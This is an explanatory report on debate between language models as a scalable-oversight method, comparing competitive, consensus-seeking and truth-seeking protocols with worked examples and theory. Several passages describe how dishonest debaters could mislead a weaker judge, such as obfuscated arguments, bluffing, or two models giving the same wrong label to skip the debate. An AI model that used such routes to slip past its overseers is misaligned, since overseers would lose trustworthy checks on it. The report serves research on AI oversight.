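# Truth-seeking, competitive and consensus-seeking debate among language models

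## Three ways to set up a debate between language models

In a debate between language models, two or more models exchange written arguments about a question before anyone settles on an answer. The models are ordinary chatbots such as GPT or Claude, and a program pastes each model's message into the next prompt of the others. Designs differ in how many models take part and whether they come from the same developer, but the most important difference here is whether the models are told to win, to agree, or to help find out what is true.

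People set up debates between language models for two reasons. One is to get better answers, since a model that makes a mistake when working alone may notice it when it reads another model's reasoning. The other is to help a weaker overseer, often a person, supervise a stronger AI system, a problem researchers call *scalable oversight*. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described the problem in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Debate might help because a person who can't check a long proof might still be able to follow two experts arguing about one line of it.

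### Winning over a judge

Research on debate as a way to supervise AI began at OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's.

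The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In its example, two players debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both players are good, each raises the strongest objection available, so the judge has to assess only the last disputed point instead of surveying every destination.

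Irving and colleagues meant this as a training method. The agents would learn to win by playing many games against copies of themselves, and afterwards would give answers without debating. Language models were too weak to test this in 2018, so the team used images of handwritten digits. Two agents revealed pixels to a simple classifier that acted as the judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. That is a large gain, but a classifier can't be flattered or confused by rhetoric, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge.

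In this game, an agent that changes its mind loses. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, Bob wins, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues conceded that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They accepted the rule because they had in mind fully trained agents, which would have found their best argument before the game began. Many later experiments used ordinary chatbots without that training.

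### Sharing answers

The other line of work dropped the judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of ChatGPT answer a question independently, and none had a side to defend. Each copy then read the others' answers and was asked to update its own, a step that could be repeated. The copies almost always ended up agreeing on one answer.

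On arithmetic problems, accuracy was 67% for one model alone, 69% for a majority vote among three copies and 82% after the three debated. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and debate's lead over voting was within the margin of error. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which a vote among the first answers could not achieve. However, the vote used one answer from each copy, while debate had every copy answer again after reading the others, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

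Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers train chatbots to please users. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, an early sign that models can agree too easily.

### The truth-seeking alternative

By 2025 several groups had reported that debate often did no better than a single model. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) blamed the goals that the usual designs give debaters. Debaters told to win have a reason to bluff, and those told to agree have a reason to drop an objection that matters. They sorted earlier work into *competitive* and *consensus-seeking* debate and proposed a third kind, which they call collaborative and this report calls *truth-seeking*. In this kind, debaters add missing evidence, test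 both sides for contradictions and concede valid points, whichever side benefits. Their version is called ColMAD. In another version, Disagreement Resolution, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models look for the crux of their dispute and may change sides.

The three kinds of debate differ in the aim written into the instructions, but the boundaries between them are not sharp. A ColMAD debater still starts out defending an assigned answer, as in a competitive debate. Disagreement Resolution stops as soon as the two models agree, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as truth-seeking in one place and consensus-seeking in another.

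### One question under three sets of instructions

Suppose two models are given a museum's notice. The museum closes on Mondays, except on public holidays. On public holidays it opens from 10:00 to 15:00. Last entry is one hour before closing. The models are asked whether a visitor who arrives at 14:30 on Easter Monday, a public holiday, can get in. The correct answer is no, because last entry was at 14:00. Model A first answers yes because the museum is open until 15:00. Model B first answers no, which is correct, but its reasoning is wrong because it considers only the Monday rule and overlooks the holiday exception.

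In a competitive debate, A is told to convince the judge that the answer is yes, and B that it is no. A quotes the holiday exception and calls B's case a misreading, and A is right on that point. B cannot concede. It has a strong motive to search the notice again, and it may find the last-entry rule and win. If it doesn't find the rule, it can only repeat the Monday line with more confidence. If A finds the rule first, it has good reason not to mention it. After reading the exchange, the judge chooses an answer.

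Under consensus-seeking instructions, each model reads the other's answer and updates its own. A's answer includes the holiday exception that B missed, so B switches to yes. A finds nothing to correct, so they agree on yes, which is wrong. With three or more models, a majority vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

In a truth-seeking debate, both models are instructed to look for what the other missed, check both answers against the notice and admit good points. B admits that the museum is open. It then checks both answers against the rest of the notice and reports the last-entry rule, and A concedes. The judge reads a transcript that contains the rule and both concessions, and answers no.

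The example is designed to show the effect of the instructions. An observant competitive debater would have got the answer right, and two truth-seeking debaters who missed the third line would have got it wrong.

### Persuasion and inquiry

Philosophers of argument had already drawn a similar distinction. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by their starting point, the participants' aims and the purpose of the dialogue as a whole. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reprints the classification. A *persuasion dialogue* starts from conflicting points of view, and each party tries to persuade the other of its own thesis. An *inquiry dialogue* starts from an open problem, and the parties work together to prove a proposition or to show that it can't be proved on the existing evidence.

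Chen and colleagues liken competitive debate to the first type and ColMAD to the second. The comparison is helpful but loose. A contest before a judge is closer to what Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, calls a debate proper, in which each side's real aim is to win over a third party and arguments can succeed without being very rational. Inquiry in Walton's sense discourages retraction, because it tries to build only on what the parties have already established, whereas truth-seeking debate between models depends on retraction. Such debate starts from a clash of answers, as persuasion does, but has the same goal as inquiry.

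### Terms for the experiments

The *judge* is the model or person who reads the transcript and gives the final answer. In oversight experiments, the judge is weaker than the debaters or lacks a text that they can see. This isn't always true in other experiments. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the judge is the same model as the first debater. A *round* is one cycle in which every debater speaks once after seeing the earlier messages. The independent answers at the start don't count as a round here, although Du and colleagues label them "Round 1" in their illustration. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, number them zero. "Two rounds" can therefore mean different amounts of discussion in different papers.

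Researchers compare debate with simpler procedures. One is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, where one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) warns that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

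*Independent voting* is a harder test. Models answer without seeing each other's answers, and the most common answer wins. When all the answers come from one model, the method is called *self-consistency*. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled up to 40 lines of reasoning per question and found that more samples improved accuracy. A debate that uses as much compute as ten separate answers should beat a vote among ten separate answers.

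A *matched budget* comparison allows each method the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or the same number of model calls. Which method does better can depend on which count is matched, because a debater's call in a late round includes the whole transcript so far and therefore uses far more tokens than a call that asks a new question.

A *mixed pair* consists of two debaters built on different models. This is appealing because two different models make fewer of the same mistakes than two copies of one model. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfect referee, who always sided with whichever model was right, would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. These figures are upper bounds, because no real judge is that good.

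### Scoring a search for errors

Some of the experiments ask models to find errors in other models' work, and there the choice of score can change the verdict. Take ten responses, six with an error and four without. A careful checker flags five of them, and four of those five really contain an error. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 4/5. Its *recall*, the share of the errors that it catches, is 4/6. The *F2 score* combines the two and weights recall more heavily, so that a missed error costs more than a false alarm:

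F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the checker's accuracy on the erroneous responses (4/6) and its accuracy on the sound ones (3/4, because it wrongly flagged one). We can compare this checker with one that flags all ten responses without reading them.

| | Precision | Recall | F2 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checker | 80% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
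| Flags everything | 60% | 100% | 88% | 50% |

The lazy checker wins easily on F2 but does no better than blind guessing on balanced accuracy. This matters because Chen and colleagues rely mainly on F2. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses in the benchmark they use contain an error, so flagging every response would score an F2 of about 89. A score in the eighties there does not by itself prove that a method can tell good work from bad. F2 is still useful where a missed error is much worse than a wasted check, but anyone judging a gain in F2 also needs to look at the false alarms.

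### Two open questions

The first question is which design, including independent voting, gives the most accurate answers for the same amount of compute. The second is whether more rounds improve accuracy. Du and colleagues found further gains as they added rounds. Wynn and colleagues used much the same procedure on groups of models of mixed ability and found many cases in which accuracy fell over successive rounds, even when the stronger models were in the majority.

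## How the truth-seeking protocols work

### ColMAD, from first answers to verdict

ColMAD, which Chen and colleagues designed mainly for error detection, begins with two models working separately. Each model sees a request to a language model together with the response, and decides whether the response contains an error. Violating even one instruction in the request counts as an error. The model explains its reasoning and ends with the label "error" or "no error".

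A program then compares the labels. If they match, the shared label becomes the final answer and no debate takes place. This *agreement gate* saves a lot of work, since the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments disagreed only about 25% to 40% of the time. It also limits what debate can achieve, because even a perfect judge can't correct a mistake that both models make. If the models disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two labels, and the result depends on whether the judge can tell which.

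The competitive debates in the same experiments had no gate, so they also covered items on which the two models agreed. ColMAD scored higher than these debates, but some of its lead could have come from the gate rather than the instructions. To check this, Chen and colleagues added the gate to competitive debate, which then did better but still scored below ColMAD with every pair of models.

When the two debaters' labels differ, their first answers become the start of a transcript. In each round, both debaters read everything from the earlier rounds and look for points that the other missed. They write at the same time, so neither can reply to the other's latest message until the next round. After the last round, the judge reads the whole transcript, explains its reasoning and picks a label.

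### What a debater writes in one turn

In each turn, a debater first works things out in a private text and then writes an argument. The judge sees only the argument, which has a word limit. The argument may not end with a summary, because more rounds may follow.

The private text starts with two to four *decisive tests*, which are concrete checks that would settle the dispute, such as whether the response breaks a stated requirement or contradicts itself. The debater must apply each test to both sides. If its own side fails one, it must revise its claim or say where the claim stops applying. In its argument, the debater then lists every test with a pass or fail for each side and the evidence behind it. The debater applies the tests only by reasoning in writing, and no program runs them, so it can record a pass that a careful reader would not give.

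Each debater supports its claims with two to four passages copied from the task, preferably ones not yet quoted. Once the debaters have finished, a program searches the task for an exact match to each quote and marks the quote as verified or unverified. The judge's instructions include a warning that unverified quotes may not be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues took this system from the study by Kenton and colleagues.

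Exact matching is an easy way to catch an invented requirement, but it confirms only that the quoted words appear in the task. In the museum example, the model with the wrong answer could quote the holiday opening hours word for word and pass the check, because its mistake was ignoring the next line of the notice. The check also rejects accurate paraphrases.

The other parts of the turn are meant to make the debater less one-sided. It has to find the strongest correct point on the other side (a *steelman*) and either accept it or explain its limits. It also writes a *self-audit*, one short clause that names a way its own argument could fail. It ends with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1, which should help the judge decide how much weight to give the argument. This helps only if the confidence is reliable, and Chen and colleagues note that language models express high confidence in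 claims they can't verify. The quote check, the confidence and the self-audit may matter less than the general instruction to cooperate, since removing all three together lowered the average F2 score by only 0.6 points.

### Assigned answers and a reward that nobody pays

A ColMAD debater must defend its assigned answer, but it must also "surface decisive errors (in either side), adopt valid points" and move towards the best-supported conclusion. The design deliberately keeps some opposition so that, if the models follow their instructions, the judge always reads a case for each answer, even when one debater has conceded a good deal.

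These demands can conflict, for example when a debater becomes convinced that its assigned answer is wrong. The prompt has no rule for this case. The debater can accept the opponent's point, and because the form has separate lines for the answer it defends and its final label, it could defend one answer and end with the other. It also has to prepare a note on any change in its view, but the form for the public argument has no line for that note. The judge's prompt still presents the two debaters as arguing for opposite answers. The judge in ColMAD therefore has to notice a concession in the text.

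The second thing to be clear about is the incentive. The debater's prompt contains a list of four "judging priorities" to optimise for:

- tests that would reverse the result if they failed
- verified quotes
- new points, with penalties for repetition and unsupported claims
- accurate confidence and a willingness to adopt the opponent's valid points

Nobody scores the debaters on these four priorities, although the list looks like a scoring scheme. Chen and colleagues did not train the debaters, and a debater that repeats itself faces no penalty. The priorities don't appear in the judge's prompt, which asks the judge to work out which debater is correct and to watch for unverified quotes. If the list has an effect, it is because chatbots tend to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ColMAD relies on prompting. They suggest training debaters with a reward for the information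 that each message adds, but leave this to future work.

### One round on a faulty maths problem

One of the tasks in Chen and colleagues' benchmark is to check maths problems that a language model wrote to order. Here is an invented case of the same kind. The request sets three rules:

- "The answer must be a whole number greater than 20."
- "Write every number in digits."
- "Mention at least two people."

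The response reads: "Ana packs 6 boxes with 4 pears in each. She gives three pears to Ben. How many pears does she have left?" The answer is 21, which satisfies the first rule, and the names Ana and Ben satisfy the third. But "three" is written as a word, which breaks the second rule, so the correct label is "error".

Model A, working alone, calculates 21, counts two people and answers "no error". Model B subtracts 4 pears instead of 3, gets 20 and answers "error" because 20 is not greater than 20. B's label is correct even though its subtraction is wrong. The debate begins because the two labels differ.

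A's first test is whether the answer exceeds 20. It shows that 24 − 3 = 21 and records a pass for its own side and a fail for B's. Its second test, on the number of people, is also a pass. A cites the first rule but writes "above 20" instead of the request's "greater than 20". It concedes, as B's strongest point, that an answer of 20 would be an error. In its self-audit, it notes that it may have overlooked a rule about format. It concludes "no error" with a confidence of 0.8.

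B writes at the same time. It repeats its calculation, gets 21 and records a fail against its own objection. It then checks the remaining rules, quotes the one about digits exactly and points to the word "three". It accepts A's arithmetic as the strongest opposing point, but adds that the arithmetic is irrelevant to how the numbers are written. In its self-audit, it notes that a lenient reader might forgive a single word. It ends with "error" and a confidence of 0.9.

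The program marks B's quote as verified and A's as unverified, although A's paraphrase was accurate. The judge can see that both sides now accept 21 and that the only unresolved issue is the word "three", which it can find in the response. The judge answers "error". In a second round, A would see B's discovery for the first time and could concede.

If B had admitted its slip and found nothing else, the transcript would have contained a concession and no objection, and the judge would probably have answered "no error". A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and withdrawing that reason then removes the only argument for the answer. A competitive debater that refused to concede might at least have kept the judge in doubt. Admitting mistakes helps here only if the debaters keep searching afterwards, so the request for new tests and new quotes in each turn is more important than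 it looks.

### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang and colleagues let the models change sides. Their protocol draws on human mediation and on Double Crux, a technique for settling disputes in which two people look for the point underlying their disagreement. This point, the *crux*, can be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question on which the larger one depends.

Two models, which Jiang and colleagues call consultants, answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasoning in four or five steps. In the experiments they went on to discuss only questions on which they disagreed and exactly one of them was right. A turn then runs as follows:

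1. Each consultant compares the two arguments and identifies the crux.
2. It updates its belief about which answer is correct.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
4. It writes a new argument.

If the two answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise there is another turn, up to a maximum of five, and then the judge decides.

The prompts are looser than this description and don't use the word "crux". A consultant lists every concrete conflict it can find, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and records whether it, the other consultant or neither has the stronger argument on each. It gives its belief as "low", "medium" or "high". The formal protocol only lets a consultant keep its own answer or adopt the other's, but the prompt allows any of the listed options, so a consultant could move to a third one. Unlike ColMAD, the protocol has no program to check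 quotes, so only the two consultants scrutinize the evidence before the judge reads the result.

The discussion can end in four ways, depending on what each consultant does. R is the consultant that started with the correct answer, and W is the other one.

- R keeps its answer and W adopts it. Both are now right, which Jiang and colleagues call *truth-consensus*.
- R adopts W's answer and W keeps it. Both are now wrong, and the pair has fallen into an *agreement trap*.
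- Both keep their answers, and they are still divided when the turns run out.
- Both change their answers. They are still divided, but each now holds the other's original view.

Jiang and colleagues group the last two together as *disagreement collapse*. A swap can happen because both consultants update at the same moment. In one published transcript, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had to make 24 using the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 once each, and pick the intermediate result from five listed values. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the correct choice is 3/7. Claude began with 3/7 and GPT-4o with 6. They swapped answers in the first turn and swapped back in the second. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again, and Claude stayed there because it had noticed the crux, which was that GPT-4o's route, 3 × 7 + 3, uses only three of the four numbers. GPT-4o changed its answer in every turn and reported high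 confidence each time. An ordinary competitive debate on the same puzzle also led the judge to the right answer.

When the consultants agree, the judge must check whether their shared reasoning is sound, and it may overrule them. When they disagree, it picks the stronger case or rejects both. Jiang and colleagues advise the judge to look for logical coherence rather than rely on its own knowledge of the subject, because the judge is weaker than the consultants. In practice, the judges almost never overruled an agreement.

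The protocol resembles consensus-seeking debate in that it stops when the consultants agree, but they are not prompted to agree. A consultant that changes its answer must record which conflicts it lost and why. If it is not persuaded, it can keep its answer until the turns run out and leave the dispute to the judge. The judge is separate from the two consultants and can reject an answer even when they agree on it.

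Still, the practical difference is smaller than the description suggests. Both pairs of consultants ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judges went along with them, so the answer they agreed on was usually the final one. Jiang and colleagues also tested different instructions, with one version telling a consultant to make the other side feel validated and reach consensus quickly, and another telling it to pursue correctness even at the expense of consensus. On 126 graduate-level science questions, the judge got between 84 and 86 right under every version. If the wording of the aim mattered as much as the case for truth-seeking debate implies, the first version should have noticeably lowered the judge's score. Perhaps the models largely ignored the added instructions, or perhaps reading the other side's full reasoning influences them more than any stated goal.

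### A critic that may agree

Both designs so far require an initial disagreement. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one of the models decides whether there is one. A *proposer* writes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a *critic* reads it and declares whether it agrees. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, again writing at the same time, and neither may change its position once the speeches begin. A weaker judge then rules on whether the proposer's solution is correct.

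Since the judge rules on the solution rather than choosing between the speakers, both can win or both can lose. Elasky and Nakasako used this idea in an earlier study, published in February 2026, in which all participants chose their own positions, because they thought researchers should not train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. The study by Kenton and colleagues had already included a version in which only one debater chose its answer and its opponent had to disagree.

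The critic only has to check a solution, not write a rival one, and Elasky and colleagues found that checking is easier for the models. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own, but judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time.

In ColMAD, a match between the models' labels settles the answer. In the proposer-critic design, the speeches go ahead even when the critic agrees with the proposer, though the exchange is then arguably closer to a second opinion than to a debate. The judge can still reject a solution that both models support, so shared mistakes can still be caught. However, the judge is weaker than either debater and, when they agree, has no named flaw to examine. This matters because the critics' errors were mostly endorsements of wrong solutions and seldom invented objections.

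Elasky and colleagues used prompted models without further training, but the team has also proposed a reward rule for training debaters in this format. Unlike Irving and colleagues' zero-sum game, the proposed rule is *mixed-sum*, because it sets the two sides against each other only when the critic objects:

| | Critic agrees | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | No reward for either | Proposer gains, critic loses |
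| Solution is wrong | Both lose | Proposer loses, critic gains |

For the proposer this is straightforward. A wrong solution always costs it something and a right one never does. The critic's position is more complicated. Suppose that every gain or loss is one point, and that the critic believes the solution is right with probability *p*. Its expected reward for each choice is:

Agree: −(1 − *p*)

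Object: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

Objecting has a higher expected score than agreeing whenever *p* is below 2/3. A critic that assigns a 60% probability to the solution being right has an expected loss of 0.4 points if it agrees and 0.2 if it objects. The rule therefore discourages lazy agreement, the error critics tended to make. But it also gives critics an incentive to argue against solutions they rate as probably right, and letting participants choose their positions was meant to avoid that kind of training. A smaller penalty for shared errors, or a small reward for agreeing with a right solution, would lower the threshold.

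The rule also requires a reliable way to check whether the solution is right, such as hidden tests for a programming problem. If the only check is a weak judge, two debaters who agree on a wrong solution that the judge accepts will escape the penalty.

### The designs side by side

| | ColMAD | Disagreement Resolution | Open proposer-critic debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions | Yes, one assigned answer each | No | Critic chooses at the start, then both are fixed |
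| Freedom to concede | Can accept points, but keeps its assigned answer | Can adopt the other's answer in any turn | Critic can agree at the start, but nobody can switch later |
| Evidence checks | A program matches quotes; debaters test both sides | Consultants list conflicts and say who has the stronger argument | Critic checks the solution; judge checks the critic |
| Stopping rule | No debate if first labels match; otherwise a set number of rounds | Agreement, or five turns | Two rounds of speeches, even if the critic agrees |
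| Who decides | Judge picks a label, unless the first labels match | Judge, who may overrule an agreement | Judge rules on the proposer's solution |

Letting debaters concede is riskier the less one trusts the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that their consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a fundamentally dishonest model would be as much a problem for their protocol as for competitive debate. ColMAD offers a little more protection, because once the first labels differ, each answer has a debater instructed to defend it. But two dishonest models can avoid the debate by giving the same wrong label at the start. In the proposer-critic design, a dishonest critic could agree with the proposer's wrong answer, and the judge would then have to find the error without help.

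## What theory says about the incentives

Theorists set the prompts aside and ask how often the judge would be right if debaters actually pursued a given goal and did it well. Their published results appear to conflict. One group proves that competition guarantees no improvement, while another proves that it can make honesty the winning strategy. There are also proofs that discussion does better than a vote and that it adds nothing to one. Most of the conflict comes from different assumptions about what a message can do.

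### The judge's arithmetic

Chen and colleagues start from a question with two possible labels, "error" and "no error". Before any debate, the judge has the debaters' first answers and reasoning, which they call X₀. The judge weighs these with a *log-likelihood ratio*, which is positive when the evidence points towards an error and negative when it points the other way:

Λ₀ = log [P(X₀ | error) / P(X₀ | no error)] + log [P(error) / P(no error)]

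The second term reflects how common errors are. Each debate message adds a term of the same form as the first, and the judge answers "error" if the total is above zero.

Suppose the judge starts undecided, with log odds of zero. A message from A that is four times as likely to appear when there is an error as when there is none adds log 4. A reply from B that is twice as likely to appear when there is no error subtracts log 2. The total is log 2, or two-to-one odds (a 67% probability) that there is an error. Simple addition works only if the messages are separate pieces of evidence, so if B had repeated A's point, the judge should not count it twice.

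The three kinds of debate differ in what a debater tries to maximise:

- A competitive debater maximises the probability that the judge picks its answer.
- Consensus-seeking debaters maximise the probability that their answers match.
- A truth-seeking debater maximises the *conditional mutual information* between its message and the correct label. This is the average amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about the label, given everything said before. Repeating a point earns nothing, even if the point is true.

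Chen and colleagues then compare the judge's *risk*, meaning the probability of a wrong verdict, and derive an ordering:

truth-seeking ≤ consensus-seeking ≤ no debate = competitive

### Why a contest can produce empty messages

The claim that competitive debate is no better than none comes from the theory of *cheap talk*, in which a sender can choose any message without penalty, whatever the truth is. Chen and colleagues take the idea from *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Cheap-talk games have a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour, because the sender can't influence a listener who ignores the messages, and the listener can't learn anything from messages that carry no information.

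The proof has two steps. First, a sensible judge does no worse with a debate than without one, because it can always ignore the transcript. Second, a debater who cares only about winning picks the words that best sway the judge, and if those words affect its reward only through the judge's decision, they can be the same whether its answer is right or wrong. When they are, the judge learns nothing from the transcript, and the risk is the same as without a debate.

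This argument predicts that debates will be useless, not that they will be harmful. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, competitive debate often scored well below a single model. To explain this, they have to assume that real judges are persuaded by confident or invented claims instead of discounting them, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the game.

### What filtering removes

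Chen and colleagues treat consensus-seeking debate as a filter that keeps only the parts of a transcript that both debaters accept. They then apply the *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, which implies that cutting or rearranging a text cannot increase the information it contains about anything outside the text. If the museum's last-entry rule appears only in a passage that the debaters dispute, the filter removes it, and the judge cannot recover it from the remaining text. An ideal judge therefore does at least as well with the whole transcript as with the filtered one.

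The inequality is sound, but it compares two versions of one transcript, whereas the ordering compares two different debates. Models told to agree would write different messages from models told to look for gaps, and the proof doesn't show which would be more informative. To derive the ordering from the inequality, we have to assume that truth-seeking debaters would produce at least as much useful material as the others, and that extra text never confuses the judge.

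The theoretical model gives too favorable a picture of consensus-seeking debate in one respect. Its judge sees both first answers as well as the agreed text, and so could disregard a bad agreement. The usual design has no judge, so if one language model persuades another to abandon the right answer, that answer is lost.

### Information that never changes the verdict

Chen and colleagues also state that truth-seeking debate is strictly better than no debate whenever its messages carry any information about the label. This is too strong. Take a judge who gives one answer a probability of 0.9. A message will raise this to 0.95, with a chance of 6/7, or lower it to 0.6, with a chance of 1/7. The message is informative, since it always moves the judge's belief. But the judge gives the same answer either way, and the average risk is

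6/7 × 0.05 + 1/7 × 0.40 = 0.10

which is exactly the risk before the message. For the risk to fall, some messages must push the judge past 50%. If the bad news lowered the probability to 0.4 instead, with a chance of 1/11, and the good news still raised it to 0.95, the judge would sometimes switch and the risk would drop to about 0.08.

The proof fails because a change in the judge's belief does not always improve its decision. Chen and colleagues do use the right condition for consensus-seeking debate, where they say that filtering does harm if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have reversed the verdict. The weaker claim that an ideal judge is no worse off with a truth-seeking transcript still holds. This error may also matter less for ColMAD than the example suggests, because ColMAD's agreement gate leaves only disputed cases. In those cases, the judge's confidence probably starts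 closer to 50%, so modest evidence can change the answer.

### Different yardsticks for different debates

When a game has more than one equilibrium, Chen and colleagues score competitive debate at the one that is worst for the judge, but truth-seeking and consensus-seeking debate at the one that is best, so their ranking of the three is partly a result of how they define them.

For example, suppose errors and sound responses are equally common and a truth-seeking debater knows the correct label. It could write "error" whenever there is one, or only and always when there is none. Both habits earn the maximum reward, because either removes all uncertainty for a reader who knows which one is in use. But a judge who must decide in advance how to read the messages, without knowing the habit, can't do better than chance in the worse of the two cases. Under the same worst-case standard as competitive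 debate, truth-seeking debate therefore guarantees nothing either. Chatbots do normally use "error" to mean error, but a judge who relies on that is relying on their honesty. The reward is for being informative, and a debater that consistently lies can earn it too.

Even when competition is scored more generously, no equilibrium makes the verdict more accurate if both debaters know the correct label and their arguments are cheap talk. Cheap talk means that debaters can make any claim without penalty, whether or not it is true. A debater's best chance of winning then depends only on how the judge reacts to words, so it is the same whether the debater's answer is right or wrong. The theoretical case against competitive debate therefore depends heavily on the cheap-talk assumption.

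### Evidence that the judge can check

When a program checks quotes, debate is no longer purely cheap talk, because the truth limits which messages a debater can send. A debater in the museum example can write whatever it likes about opening hours, but it can produce a verified quote of a last-entry rule only if the notice contains one. The babbling proof therefore no longer applies as it stands. Chen and colleagues based their competitive baseline on the study by Kenton and colleagues, whose competitive debates already had this check, so Chen and colleagues' theorem may poorly describe the debates they ran.

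Economists have a separate theory for evidence that people can withhold but can't forge. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), found that competition does not always bring out the relevant facts when the decision-maker is naive or badly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for much of what the decision-maker lacks. In the museum example, the debater who answers "no" gains by quoting the last-entry rule, which its opponent would rather not mention. This works only if that debater finds the rule and the judge understands why it matters.

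Quotes also show a limit of the information model. In error detection, the judge already has the whole task. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a quote of a line it had already read, so for such a reader the quote has zero mutual information with the label. Real judges benefit because they overlooked the line or failed to see what follows from it. The formula measures only new facts, so it leaves out much of what a good debater does here, which is to point out facts the judge already has. Chen and colleagues' model can cover this only if X₀ stands for what the judge has noticed and understood, not for everything it could read.

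### Guarantees for competitive debate

The theory behind Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie relies on breaking claims into parts. If a large claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims offered to support it must also be false. The opponent picks that one, the first debater has to defend it with still smaller claims, and this repeats until they reach a single point that the judge can check. With ten supporting claims at each of six levels, the full argument has a million final points, but the judge has to check only one.

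This works only if the honest debater can tell which part is false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) points out that the original framework assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater can do. The paper's alternative works for debaters with realistic limits, but on a narrower class of problems.

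In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts so that one is false and neither side can find it. For example, quick tests can show that a huge number, the product of two large primes, isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide all the possible factors into ranges and assert, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest opponent knows that one of these assertions is false but has no practical way to tell which.

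*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a remedy. One debater, the *prover*, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each part is true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates. If the prover can't tell the false part from the true ones either, it can't reliably find an estimate to beat, so it gains little from hiding the flaw.

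*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the guarantee's conditions before improving on them. The problem must break down in a *stable* way, so that small errors about the parts don't change the answer to the whole. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also ensures only that, for each dishonest strategy, the estimator has some winning reply. That reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way, and a debater in training would have to discover it.

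Their own protocol, published in October 2026, is simpler. Alice defends a claim by breaking it into parts and saying which of them are true. Bob can object that her argument is too fragile, or he can pick one part for the next level of debate. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding an error, without knowing beforehand where the errors are.

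If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single wrong entry could overturn her claim, and a random pick would find it one time in 50. Bob could then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she would lose. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number from computational theory called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, which is 4 in the first case. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part at each level, so over *d* levels he has at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of catching a lie. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that lower bound is 1 in 64, so in about 300 repetitions Bob would have a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once, even though the full argument could contain 99³, or roughly 970,000, final claims.

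Under this protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy* on each individual question, meaning that it works whatever the opponent does. If the claim is true, Alice can always win by decomposing it honestly. If it is false, Bob wins almost every time just by following the rules. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can need substantially fewer checks if it treats human judgments as a black box that only returns answers.

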